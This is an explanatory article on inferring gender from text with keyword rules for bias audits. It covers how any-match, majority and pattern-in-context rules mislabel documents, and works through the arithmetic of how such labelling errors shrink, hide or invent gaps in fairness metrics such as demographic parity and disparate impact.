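# Inferring gender from text by keyword search, and the errors this brings into bias audits

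## How keyword rules assign gender to documents

A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, or how a collection of texts represents those groups. An audit of a program that screens job applications might compare how often it recommends women and men, which requires a gender label on every application. Many text collections have no such labels, so auditors of language systems (programs that classify, translate or write text) often make their own with a keyword rule, which labels a document based on the listed words or patterns it contains. For example, a rule might put documents containing "she" or "wife" in one group and documents containing "he" or "Mr" in another.

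In New York City, "bias audit" also has a legal meaning. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, a guide by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to the law on automated hiring tools, defines it as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the ratios between groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 such audits that had become public under the law. The city's rules exclude applicants whose sex is unknown from the rates by sex and require the published results to give their number.

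### Why the labels are missing

Demographic data is often incomplete because nobody collected it, people declined to answer, or an institution's records are inconsistent, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives an example of a legal limit. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data so that a malicious lender could not use it to discriminate. The paper adds that people may reasonably hesitate to answer voluntary questions about things like their sexual orientation, which makes those who do answer an unrepresentative sample. Privacy also limits what auditors receive from others, since a shared dataset with demographic labels needs stronger safeguards, as *Access Denied* (2025)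 notes.

Labelling documents by hand is slow. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, none of which came with demographic labels. The 9,000 training judgments average 1,619 words, so labelling them by hand would mean reading about 14.6 million words.

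Instead of using keyword rules, researchers can infer gender from first names or have a language model read the text. The job site Jobindex recorded gender as "Not provided" for everyone who registered a CV after September 2021, so *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) inferred it from first names, using a table of about 600,000 names with self-reported genders. This works only where the name is available. *HALF* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the applicant in European Court of Human Rights cases as male, female or unknown, and the unknown share fell from 38.6% to 15.1%. A manual review of 50 cases found no obvious systematic errors, but an error that affects 2% of cases has better than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

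### Whose gender, and gender in what sense

A gender label on a document, such as "female", must refer to a person, who may be the author, the person the document is about, or loosely anyone who appears in it. In an audit, the label is normally meant to describe one of these people, the target person, such as the writer of a restaurant review, the subject of a biography, or the applicant in a court case. A keyword search finds words but has no built-in way to tell whether they refer to that person.

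Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, distinguish the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to, and the speaker. In their example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" the addressee is male and the speaker female. Language reflects gender differently in each role. A classifier they trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time when tested on the speaker's gender and 47% of the time when tested on the gender of the person spoken about. They object to word lists partly because a list does not distinguish between these roles.

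When the target person is the author, the text may not mention their gender. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) describes guidance for library cataloguers, who also face this problem. Under this guidance, cataloguers should not assume gender identity from names or pictures, but should rely on explicit statements in official sources or on pronouns in sources such as the biography on a book's cover.

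"Gender" has several senses here. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and it may be neither male nor female. Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes. German *Mädchen*, "girl", is grammatically neuter, whatever the girl's identity. English has no grammatical gender, but it has what Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, call lexical gender, where a word is masculine or feminine by meaning, as with "mother", "prince" or "policewoman". They treat English pronouns separately, as referential gender, because "she" refers to a particular person and presents her as female. Neither kind of word maps one-to-one onto gender identity, so a keyword rule can at best recover how the writer described someone.

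Researchers also have to decide which words have lexical gender. They usually compile the lists by hand, but Bartl and Leavy object that such lists go out of date and depend on the compilers' judgement. Their program instead looks up each word in Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. It keeps the first four definitions in each source and the first twenty words of each definition, and counts words from five pairs: woman/man, female/male, wife/husband, daughter/son and mother/father. A definition of "nun" that begins "a woman belonging to a religious order" adds one to the feminine count. For each source, the program labels the word feminine or masculine according to which count is higher, or neutral if the counts are equal (including zero). It then combines the three labels by vote. Before looking a word up, the program checks for endings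 such as -man and -woman and assigns gender from those alone, because definitions can leave gender out, as when WordNet defines "businessman" as a person in business. An exception keeps "human" from being labelled masculine.

The combined vote was right for 87% of 134 test words and for 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia. Both figures are probably somewhat too high. Bartl and Leavy chose their settings (four definitions, twenty words and five pairs) by trying values on the same 134 test words. The 515 nouns came from a pool of 12,643, which was too many to label by hand. The researchers kept only nouns that at least one of the three sources had marked as gendered, so a gendered noun that all three missed could not count as an error.

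WordNet defines "widow" as a woman whose husband is dead, so "woman" and "husband" cancel out and the entry wrongly scores as neutral. "Crew" scores as masculine because its definitions mention men more often than women. "Nurse" and "soprano" score as feminine, and an auditor who copied "nurse" into a list of feminine words would count documents about male nurses as documents about women.

### Four ways to turn words into a label

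The simplest rule, any-match, puts a document in a group if it contains at least one word from the auditor's list for that group. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) describes a version for Twitter profile biographies. Its list for women includes "she/her", "queen", "mother" and "wife", and its list for men includes "he/him", "king", "husband" and "son". With two lists, the auditor must also decide how to handle a text that matches both. The researchers then used the resulting labels as ground truth to test a classifier that guesses gender from names, so any error in the word lists carries over into the classifier's score. The words are a reasonable choice for profiles, where "wife" usually describes the writer, but El Kacemi and colleagues applied an any-match rule to court judgments, where "wife" often refers to someone else.

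A majority rule counts matches from a list of masculine words and a list of feminine words, then assigns the gender with more matches. Dinan and colleagues applied this rule to utterances as a baseline for their own method. They labeled an utterance neutral if the counts tied or if it had no gendered words, so "neutral" covered conversations about a married couple as well as conversations about the weather.

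A pattern-in-context rule finds a term for the target person, such as "the applicant", and accepts a gendered title, pronoun or family word only if it is attached to that term. In *FairLex*, a set of legal datasets for fairness testing, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) looked for phrases such as "The applicant's husband" and "The applicant, Mr A". "Mr" indicates the applicant's gender directly, but inferring it from "husband" requires assuming that the spouses are of different sexes.

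To infer the gender of a text's author, an auditor can search for self-descriptions. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, searched Twitter and Reddit posts for patterns such as "I am a", "I identify as" and "My gender is", each followed by one of 69 gender terms. The "I am a" pattern also requires punctuation or a conjunction after the term, to exclude phrases like "I'm a girl dad", where the gender word does not describe the writer. The list of terms can include transgender and non-binary identities, which lists of pronouns and family words mostly cannot detect.

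An invented paragraph, in the style of a court judgment, shows how far the rules can diverge:

> The applicant, Mr Novak, is a welder from Brno. In March 2009 two police officers searched the flat that he shared with his wife and mother. They showed no warrant. When his wife asked for one, an officer told her to wait outside. The applicant complained to the local prosecutor, who refused to open an investigation and closed the file in June.

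In this example, the feminine list is "she", "her", "Mrs", "wife" and "mother", and the masculine list is "he", "him", "his", "Mr", "husband" and "father". An any-match rule for the female group stops at the first "wife" and labels the document female. The majority rule counts four feminine words ("wife" twice, "mother", "her") and four masculine ones ("Mr", "he", "his" twice), so it labels the document neutral. The pattern-in-context rule matches "The applicant, Mr" and labels the document male, which is correct if the audit is about applicants.

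Small differences in wording can also change the majority result, even when nothing about the applicant changes. If the drafter had written "his wife and his mother", the count would be five to four and the label would be male. If the officer had told her to wait outside with her coat on, the label would be female.

### Whole words and unidentified documents

All of these rules depend on how the search treats word boundaries. A plain search of the Novak paragraph for the letters "he" gives eleven hits, but only one is the pronoun. The others are inside words such as "the", "searched" and "When". Two are inside "mother" and "her", so feminine words would add to the masculine count. Whole-word matching prevents this by counting the letters only when they form a complete word. Auditors usually write it as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. The list must then contain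 every form the auditor wants to count, because "wife" does not match "wives" and "woman" does not match "businesswoman".

Some documents contain no matches, or contain matches that don't determine a gender. If a rule leaves these documents unlabeled, they form an unidentified group. Chalkidis and colleagues also put cases with several applicants in this group, and kept it in their experiments but reported no results for it. The group is very large when labels depend on self-description. Wahle and colleagues have a gender label for 1.1% of tweets and 4.4% of Reddit posts, and they warn that the absence of a match means missing information and should not count as a negative. Any-match rules with a single list do count it as a negative. They have no unidentified group because they put every document without a match in the comparison group, including documents about women that use none of the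 listed words.

### Counting words without labelling documents

Researchers also use gendered word lists to count words across a whole corpus, which doesn't require assigning a gender to each document. For example, they compare the totals of "he" and "she" in the text used to train a language model. The Novak paragraph would add four to both the male and female counts, and nobody would have to decide what the paragraph is about.

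A refinement is to count which words appear near each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, describe a standard measure, pointwise mutual information, for a group word *g* and a trait word *t* that occur within a few words of each other:

PMI(*g*, *t*) = log [ P(*g*, *t*) / (P(*g*) P(*t*)) ]

Suppose "she" is the group word in 30% of all the pairs counted, "nurse" is the trait word in 10%, and the two appear together in 6%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 3% of pairs, so the ratio is 2 and the PMI is log 2, about 0.69. This describes an association in the corpus. An auditor can't use it to determine whether a model makes more mistakes on women's cases than on men's, because that requires a label on each case.

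### Error rates and fairness metrics

To find out how good the labels are, an auditor can compare them with a hand-coded sample, a set of documents that people have read and labelled. Suppose the sample has 1,000 judgments, 300 of them with a female applicant, and the results for the female group are these:

| | Applicant is a woman | Applicant is not a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Rule puts judgment in the female group | 240 | 140 |
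| Rule leaves judgment out of the female group | 60 | 560 |

The 140 are false positives and the 60 false negatives. Unidentified documents belong in the bottom row, since the rule has left them out of the group. Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of documents truly in the group that the rule places in it: 240 of 300, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of documents truly outside the group that the rule leaves out: 560 of 700, or 80%.
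- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of documents placed in the group that truly belong there: 240 of 380, or 63%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of documents left out that truly do not belong: 560 of 620, or 90%.

These rates can hide differential labelling error, which is error whose rate depends on the outcome under audit, even among documents of the same true group. For example, the error is differential if the rule finds 90% of women's cases where the model predicts a violation and 70% of those where it does not.

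The fairness metrics measure the audited model, not the keyword rule. Suppose the model predicts whether a court will find a violation, and the auditor has 100 women's cases and 100 men's. The court found a violation in half of each group. The model predicts a violation in 35 of the 50 women's cases where the court found one, and in 5 of the other 50. For the men's cases, the numbers are 27 and 3.

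- Demographic parity difference (DPD) is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, usually as an absolute value: 40% against 30%, or 0.10.
- Equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of two gaps. The true-positive rates are 70% and 54%, the false-positive rates 10% and 6%, so the gaps are 0.16 and 0.04 and the EOD is 0.16.
- Disparate impact ratio (DI) is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's: 30% over 40%, or 0.75.

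A common benchmark for DI is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio is unreliable when positive predictions are rare. With one positive prediction per hundred women and two per hundred men, DI is 0.5 while DPD is only 0.01, and a single changed prediction can erase the disparity. El Kacemi and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on DPD.

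### The case for keyword rules

Keyword rules are much faster than labeling by hand. Wahle and colleagues ran theirs over 45.2 million tweets, as well as Reddit posts. A person who spent ten seconds on each tweet and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 63 years to label the tweets alone.

Keyword rules may also be accurate enough for some purposes. Wahle and colleagues concede that trained models do better than word lists on a single sentence, but argue that lists are sufficient for comparisons across large collections. They cite work in which emotion curves drawn from word lists correlated above 0.9 with the true curves. That evidence is about emotion words, so it applies only partly to gender labels. An audit reports totals and averages, in which scattered errors matter less than they would for one person, provided the errors do not lean the same way for a whole group. Wahle and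 colleagues also forbid using their labels for profiling or for inferences about individuals.

The strongest argument for keyword rules is probably that other people can inspect and repeat them. The word lists for the Twitter biographies fit in a table of two rows. A reader who thinks "queen" is a poor sign of a woman can delete it, run the search again and see how many labels change. The same list always gives the same labels on the same text. Labels from a commercial language model may change when the company updates the model, and nobody can reproduce them once the company withdraws it.

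## Typical false positives and false negatives

The most direct way to find out how a keyword rule fails is to read the sentence around each match and the documents with no match. With two groups, one mistake usually counts as two errors. A man's document labelled female is a false positive for the female group and a false negative for the male group.

### Words about someone else

Many false positives come from words that describe a relative or another third party. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether search results favour one gender, gives the example of a nine-year-old patient who comes to a clinic with "his mother", who has trouble managing "her sons's [sic] hair". The patient is a boy, but an existing score based on word counts rates the passage as perfectly neutral because it has two masculine words and two feminine ones. An any-match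 rule for the female group would label it female.

The misspelling can change the result too. The 40-word list that El Kacemi and colleagues used on court judgments includes "son" but not "sons". A search of the passage with that list finds "mother" and "her" as female words and only "his" as a male word, so a majority rule labels the boy female. With the correct spelling, "her son's hair", a whole-word search also finds "son", and the count is tied again.

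A pattern-in-context rule avoids this error if it accepts only words attached to "the patient". But it can make mistakes when it infers gender from a spouse. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 640 short texts written by 100 people to test whether language models change or invent a person's gender when they rewrite a text. In one of these texts, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". The text doesn't give Eli's gender, but OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the phrase as "her husband". A rule that labels an applicant as a woman because the text mentions "the applicant's husband" makes the same assumption, and it mislabels every man with a husband.

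When a case has both male and female applicants, no single gender label is right. An invented example is "The first applicant, Mr A, shared the house with the second applicant, Ms B." An any-match rule for the female group labels the case female, a majority rule assigns the gender of whichever applicant the drafter mentions more often, and a pattern that stops at its first match records only Mr A. The auditor has to label each applicant separately or exclude such cases.

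Quotations can contain pronouns that refer to someone other than the person the file is about. If a man's case file quotes a neighbour's statement about his landlady, every "she" in the statement counts towards the female group. Cited cases are harder to deal with because they can mislead even a pattern-in-context rule. A judgment may summarise an earlier one in which "the applicant, Mrs B, complained about her detention". The phrase matches the pattern, but Mrs B is the applicant in the earlier case.

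*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error in a rule that checks whether a language model uses the right pronoun for a character. The rule assumes that the first pronoun in the model's text refers to that character. Two of the researchers read 2,400 of these texts and found that the rule cannot tell a wrong pronoun for the character from a correct pronoun for somebody else. It also misses wrong pronouns that come later in the text.

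### Words about nobody in particular

Some gendered words don't refer to any specific person. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to respect for "his private and family life", so a judgment that quotes it in a woman's case gains masculine words that don't refer to her. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, give the example "Every son loves his parents", where "son" and "his" refer to no particular son. "Man" can also be generic, as in "no man is above the law". These words matter most for majority rules and for any-match rules with a masculine list. Because generic "she" is much rarer, they nearly always skew results toward masculine, and the errors don't average out over a large corpus.

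The phrase "he or she" mainly affects any-match rules. Under such a rule, a sentence like "An applicant must show that he or she has tried the national courts" is enough to put any judgment in the female group. Under a majority rule, the phrase adds one to both the male and female counts, so the label stays the same.

Other false matches occur when a keyword is used in a different sense. If the search ignores capital letters, the title "Miss" also matches "applicants who miss the deadline". "Groom" is on El Kacemi and colleagues' list, presumably for weddings, but in a criminal case it may be a verb, as when an adult uses a website to groom children. Whole-word matching doesn't prevent false matches in "sister company", "mother tongue" or "the Isle of Man". El Kacemi and colleagues warn more generally that demographic terms in these judgments often refer to legal concepts and don't identify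 a person. An any-match rule is the most vulnerable to these errors because a single match triggers it. A majority rule usually still gives the right result after a stray match if the document has plenty of correct ones, and a pattern-in-context rule rarely produces such matches.

### Documents without the right words

False negatives are harder to notice because there is no matched word to check. They are common in first-person text, where the author appears as "I" and "my". In one text that Kotek and colleagues collected, the author writes that "Kelsey and I are getting married" and looks forward to calling her "my wife". The only gendered words describe Kelsey, so an any-match rule labels the author a woman whether or not that is true. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the text, it turned the author into "an honest man".

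Court documents often hide the parties' names. The European Court of Human Rights partly anonymises its judgments, and Chalkidis and colleagues could extract an applicant's gender only where the facts contained pronouns or other gendered words. "The applicant, A.B., was born in 1967" has none, and if the drafter refers to A.B. only as "the applicant" after that, no keyword rule can find the gender. The language model in *HALF* filled many of the gaps in their labels, which suggests that their patterns also missed clues in the text, although some of the model's labels may be guesses.

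A text can also name someone repeatedly without using a pronoun. Another text from Kotek and colleagues is a request for Leslie's new address that mentions Leslie four times, always by name. A human reader couldn't determine Leslie's gender either. If the name were "Margaret", most readers would assume a woman, but a search for pronouns and family words would still find nothing. Such misses may matter more as auditors examine text written by AI. Subramonian and colleagues found that language models often avoid pronouns altogether and repeat the name or occupation.

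Keyword searches also miss gendered words that the auditor didn't think to list. In *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, Bartl and Leavy (2022) report that the lists in earlier bias research range from two words to about 120. They labelled nouns from 1,000 Wikipedia articles by hand and found 205 masculine or feminine forms, 72 of them plurals. El Kacemi and colleagues' list includes "mommy" and "schoolboy", which must be rare in court judgments, but not "Mr", "Mrs", "widow", "himself" or "herself", so it would find nothing in "The applicant, a widow, represented herself." Its only plurals are "women" and "men", so it would also miss "the mothers of the missing boys".

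A missing gendered noun matters less when the text has gendered pronouns. Cao and Daumé built a set of Wikipedia passages that each contain a pronoun and the names of two people. Only 49% of the passages also had a gendered noun, and 3% had a title such as "Mrs". In biographies like these, a rule with a short list of nouns can still find most people through "he" and "she". The rule has far fewer gendered words to match in judgments that use "the applicant" in every sentence.

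Spelling and scanning errors remove matches as well. If scanning software misreads *h* as *b*, "he" becomes "be", which no spelling checker will flag. The reverse error turns "be" into "he" and creates a false match. A word that the printer split at the end of a line, such as "daugh-ter", may stay split in the digital text. Any-match and majority rules can often recover from missed matches in a long document, because other words still match. A pattern-in-context rule may depend on one phrase, so a single wrong letter in "applicant" can make it fail.

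### Non-binary people

Most keyword rules have one list for women and one for men. Chalkidis and colleagues, for instance, record only male and female applicants. If a document calls a non-binary person "they", the rule may find no match or may pick up a relative's gender. A title can also decide the label. Kotek and colleagues asked some writers to combine a feminine title with "they", and one wrote about a former teacher, Miss Wren, using "they" throughout. A rule that includes "Miss" labels this text female.

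Adding a third list for "they" doesn't solve the problem, because the word is usually plural. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports 4.9 million uses of "they" in English Wikipedia, slightly more than the 4.8 million of "she", but a large fraction of them refer to more than one person. In one test, the researchers hid the pronoun in each passage and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify it as singular or plural. The model recognised 83.3% of new plural cases when the singular training examples came from passages with "he", but only 67.7% when they came from passages with singular "they".

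Newer models make this mistake too. Kotek and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025. One text about a new neighbour reads, "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine." Gemini's version treats "they" as plural and refers to "the Jacksons".

Even a rule that picked out every singular "they" would not identify which people are non-binary, because writers also use the word for someone whose gender they don't know or don't mention. For example, another writer in the same collection phoned a roofer and reports that "they came pretty quickly", which doesn't indicate the roofer's gender.

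Neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ze", are much stronger evidence, but researchers rarely look for them. Cao and Daumé sampled about 150 papers on language technology that mention gender. Of the 56 that dealt with people's gender in English, only two considered neopronouns or "they" for a specific person. Adding neopronouns to a keyword list creates new false positives. According to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, "Xe" in Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organisation, and "ze" is mostly a Polish word. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) lists eight sets of neopronouns, whose forms include "co", "em" and "e". A whole-word search for "co" finds "co-defendant", and a search for "e" finds "e-mail" and "e.g.", because hyphens and full stops count as the end of a word.

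Some non-binary people use "she" or "he", so a rule that labels a person "female" based on "she" can be wrong even when the pronoun plainly refers to that person. The 2021 paper includes a survey of 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. Sixteen used they/them, five she/her, three he/him and one xe/xem, and six used more than one set. The sample is small and almost entirely white, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

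Changes in name or pronouns over time cause errors for transgender people of any gender. Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents by or about transgender people, including articles in which someone's name or pronouns change partway through and some that misgender their subject. If a biography uses "he" for a woman's first forty years and "she" for the last five, a majority rule will probably label her male.

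### Longer documents match more often

An any-match rule needs only one listed word, so a longer document has more chances to match. If a share *p* of all words are on the list, and each word is on it or not independently of the others, then a document of *n* words matches with probability

P(match) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one word in 500 is on the list, a 100-word text has an 18% chance of matching, a 1,000-word text 86% and a 2,000-word text 98%. One in 500 is a reasonable assumption, since "she" alone makes up about one in 940 words in the Wikipedia counts above, without counting "her", "woman" or any family words.

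If stray feminine words occur at random in documents about men, at a rate of 2 per 1,000 words, a rule that labels a document female when it finds any feminine word has a specificity of 82% on 100-word documents but only 14% on 1,000-word documents. The same word list might therefore work well on restaurant reviews and be almost useless on court judgments, which are usually much longer.

El Kacemi and colleagues' results seem to fit this prediction. Half of their training judgments have at least 984 words, and 931 of their 1,000 test judgments contain at least one of the 40 gendered words on their list. Because the list mixes masculine and feminine words, the split separates judgments that contain any of them from the 69 that contain none, rather than women from men. The researchers attribute this imbalance to the keyword method. Their 23 terms for ethnicity and minority status, such as "Kurdish"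 and "refugee", are rarer and match 136 of the same judgments.

Listed words tend to occur together, so the chance that a text matches rises more slowly with length than it would if each word occurred independently. A judgment that mentions the applicant's wife once will probably also contain "she" and "her". Suppose the listed words make up one word in 500. If they occurred independently, a 1,000-word text would have an 86% chance of matching. If they always occurred in clusters of four, a cluster would begin about once every 2,000 words, and the chance would drop to 39%.

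The matched and unmatched groups in an audit differ in length as well as gender. If the audited model makes more mistakes on long documents, the comparison can show a gender gap that is really due to length. Length affects majority rules less, because stray words of both genders partly cancel out. It affects them mostly in short texts, many of which have no gendered words and are labeled neutral.

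### What better patterns can fix

An auditor can remove many of these errors without working out whom each word refers to. The search can accept "Miss" only when it is capitalized and followed by a name, and it can delete "he or she" before counting. It can also skip quotations and extracts from statutes where the layout marks them. The auditor can easily add plurals, titles and words like "herself". Requiring a minimum number of matches per 1,000 words, instead of a single match anywhere in the text, reduces the effect of text length. "Themself" and "they/them" are more distinctive of non-binary people than "they", but a rule that relies on them will miss most non-binary people.

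Longer keyword lists can also add false positives. Adding "Mrs" finds more female applicants, but it also labels more male applicants as female because their texts mention their wives. Under an any-match rule, adding a word never removes anyone from the group, so sensitivity can't fall and specificity can't rise.

A keyword list can't show whose mother "his mother" is, or whether "the applicant, Mrs B" is the applicant in this case or an earlier one. That takes coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. Cao and Daumé ran five coreference programs on their 95 documents. The programs detected at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns and about 90% of "they", but only about 13% of neopronouns, and two of them never detected any. They did worse at linking words to the right person. The best program scored 34% on a measure that penalizes both missed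 and wrong links. Subramonian and colleagues decided against using such software because it handles neopronouns and some names badly.

Those five programs are older than today's large language models, which are better at using context. When Mousavian and colleagues tried a language model on the passage about the boy and his mother, it labelled the passage male. But a model can only use what is in the text, so for the message about Leslie, the auditor has to get the gender from another source or leave the label blank.

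## How labelling errors change group sizes and fairness metrics

A keyword rule's mistakes carry over into every figure an auditor calculates from its labels. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 court judgments, 200 with a female applicant and 800 with a male one, and a rule identifies those with a female applicant with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

### The apparent size of a group

The rule's female group consists of the women's judgments that it finds and the men's judgments that it adds by mistake. If π is the true share of women's judgments, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the observed share *q* is

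*q* = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

In the example, the share labelled female is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. The auditor would report 30% women in a corpus that has 20%, although the rule labels 86% of the judgments correctly. Of the 300 judgments labelled female, 180 are women's, so the PPV is 60%. Of the 700 labelled male, 680 are men's, so the NPV is 97.1%.

The rule overstates the number of women because there are so many more men to mislabel. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the corpus is 60% women. The rule understates the share of women above that level and overstates it below, so a corpus with no women would appear to have 15%.

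The rule also shrinks differences between corpora. Each extra percentage point in the true share adds only Se + Sp − 1 points to the observed share, here 0.75. If the true share rose from 20% to 30% over a decade, the observed share would rise from 30% to 37.5%, assuming constant error rates. But error rates can change. Any-match rules make more false matches in longer documents, so if judgments grew longer and specificity fell from 85% to 75%, the observed share would rise from 30% to 38% even if the true share of female applicants stayed at 20%.

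With more than two groups, the auditor needs the rate at which members of each group are given each label. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*) arrange these rates in a matrix and multiply it by the true group sizes to get the expected observed sizes. The formula above is the two-group case.

Labelling errors can make a group look much smaller than it is, whether the label is gender or race. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, inferred race from names for 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. A quarter of the voters were Black, but a method that uses only surnames labelled 82% of them as White and put the Black share at 5.5%. Labels from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 put it at 9.7%, partly because the model left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters.

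### Gaps shrink when errors are unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a model predicts a violation in 40% of the women's judgments and 30% of the men's, a true gap of 10 points. Suppose also that the rule's mistakes are unrelated to the predictions, so the men it labels as female have the same 30% rate as other men, and the women it misses have the same 40% rate as other women.

The group labelled female is then 60% women and 40% men, so its rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 30% = 36%. The comparison group is 2.9% women and 97.1% men, so its rate is 30.3%. The observed gap is 5.7 percentage points.

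In general, if *w* is the true rate for women and *m* the true rate for men:

observed rate, female group = PPV·*w* + (1 − PPV)·*m*

observed rate, comparison group = (1 − NPV)·*w* + NPV·*m*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved an equivalent result to train fair models on unreliable group labels. Their two noise parameters correspond to 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV. As here, they assume that each observed group is a random mixture of the true groups.

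The disparate impact ratio also moves towards 1. In the example, the true ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. The observed ratio is 30.3/36, or 0.84, which passes.

PPV and NPV depend on how common women are in the corpus, so the same rule shrinks the same gap by different amounts in different corpora. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, a true gap of 10 points changes as follows:

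| True share of women | Observed share | PPV | NPV | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.8% | 24.0% | 99.4% | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 97.1% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 85.7% | 89.5% | 7.5 points |

When women are a minority in a corpus, false positives (men labelled as women) cause most of the shrinkage in the measured gender gap. In a corpus with 20% women, a rule that misses half of them but never mislabels a man reduces a 10-point gap to 8.9 points. A rule that finds every woman but mislabels a quarter of the men reduces it to 5 points. An auditor who validates a rule on a balanced sample and then applies it to a corpus with few women will therefore underestimate how much the rule shrinks the gap.

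For true-positive rates, the auditor has to calculate PPV and NPV only among the judgments in which the court found a violation. Suppose there are 400 of these, and 40 (10%) are women's. Within this subset, the PPV is then 40%, the NPV is 98.7%, and the multiplier is 0.39, so a 16-point gap in true-positive rates would look like 6.2 points.

The other 600 judgments include 160 women's, so their multiplier is higher, at 0.64. A 12-point gap in false-positive rates would appear as 7.7 points. Because equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, it would fall from 16 points to 7.7, and it would come from false positives instead of true positives. An auditor who relied on it would focus on false positives, although the actual gap is larger for true positives.

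The formula can be tried on real incomes. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) inferred gender from the names of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 whose gender was also recorded. Their classifier labelled 81% of people correctly. Of the people it labelled as women, 97.6% were women, but it identified only 67.2% of the women in the sample. The gender gap in log income was −0.822 using the recorded genders and −0.713 using the inferred ones.

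The gap shrank, but by less than those accuracy figures predict. They imply that women were about 55% of the taxpayers and that the NPV was about 71%, which gives a multiplier of 0.68 and an expected gap of about −0.56. The most likely explanation is that the errors were related to income, and that the women the classifier missed earned more than those it found.

### Errors related to the outcome can create a gap

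Now suppose the model predicts a violation in half of each group's judgments, 100 of 200 for women and 400 of 800 for men. As before, the rule finds 180 of the women's judgments and wrongly labels 120 of the men's as women's. The model predicts a violation in 90 of the 180.

This time, those 120 judgments are family cases. They contain words such as "wife", "mother" and "daughter", which is why the rule picked them up, and the model predicts a violation in 108 of them. The counts are now:

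| | Judgments | Positive predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women correctly in the female group | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Men wrongly in the female group | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| **Observed female group** | 300 | 198 | 66% |
| **Observed comparison group** | 700 | 302 | 43% |

The audit would find a 23-point gap and a disparate impact ratio of 0.65, although the true gap is zero. Both figures would reflect a difference between family cases and other cases.

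Differential error can also hide a gap. Suppose the true rates are 50% for women and 40% for men, and the model predicts a violation in only 36 of the 120 misplaced judgments. The observed rate is then 42% in both groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can be fair with respect to an inferred group label and unfair with respect to the true one.

The auditor cannot detect the problem from overall sensitivity and specificity, which are 90% and 85% in all of these examples, whether the gap shrinks, disappears or appears where there is none. The auditor has to calculate them separately for each outcome. In the example with no real gap, specificity is 73% among men's judgments with a positive prediction and 97% among the rest.

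Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out what determines the direction of the error. They studied the practice of guessing a loan applicant's race from surname and address. Their formula has three weights, but these combine into two, and for the female group it becomes

observed rate − true rate = (1 − PPV)(*x* − *c*) − (1 − Se)(*y* − *c*)

Here *c* is the rate of positive predictions among women's documents that the rule finds, *x* the rate among men's documents that it wrongly adds, and *y* the rate among women's documents that it misses. In the example, this is 0.4 × (90% − 50%) − 0.1 × (50% − 50%), or 16 points, the difference between 66% and 50%. For the comparison group, NPV replaces PPV and specificity replaces sensitivity.

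Deriving this formula only requires sorting people into those whom the rule labels correctly, wrongly adds to the group, or misses, so it also holds for keyword labels in a large enough corpus. However, an auditor without true labels knows none of the quantities on the right-hand side.

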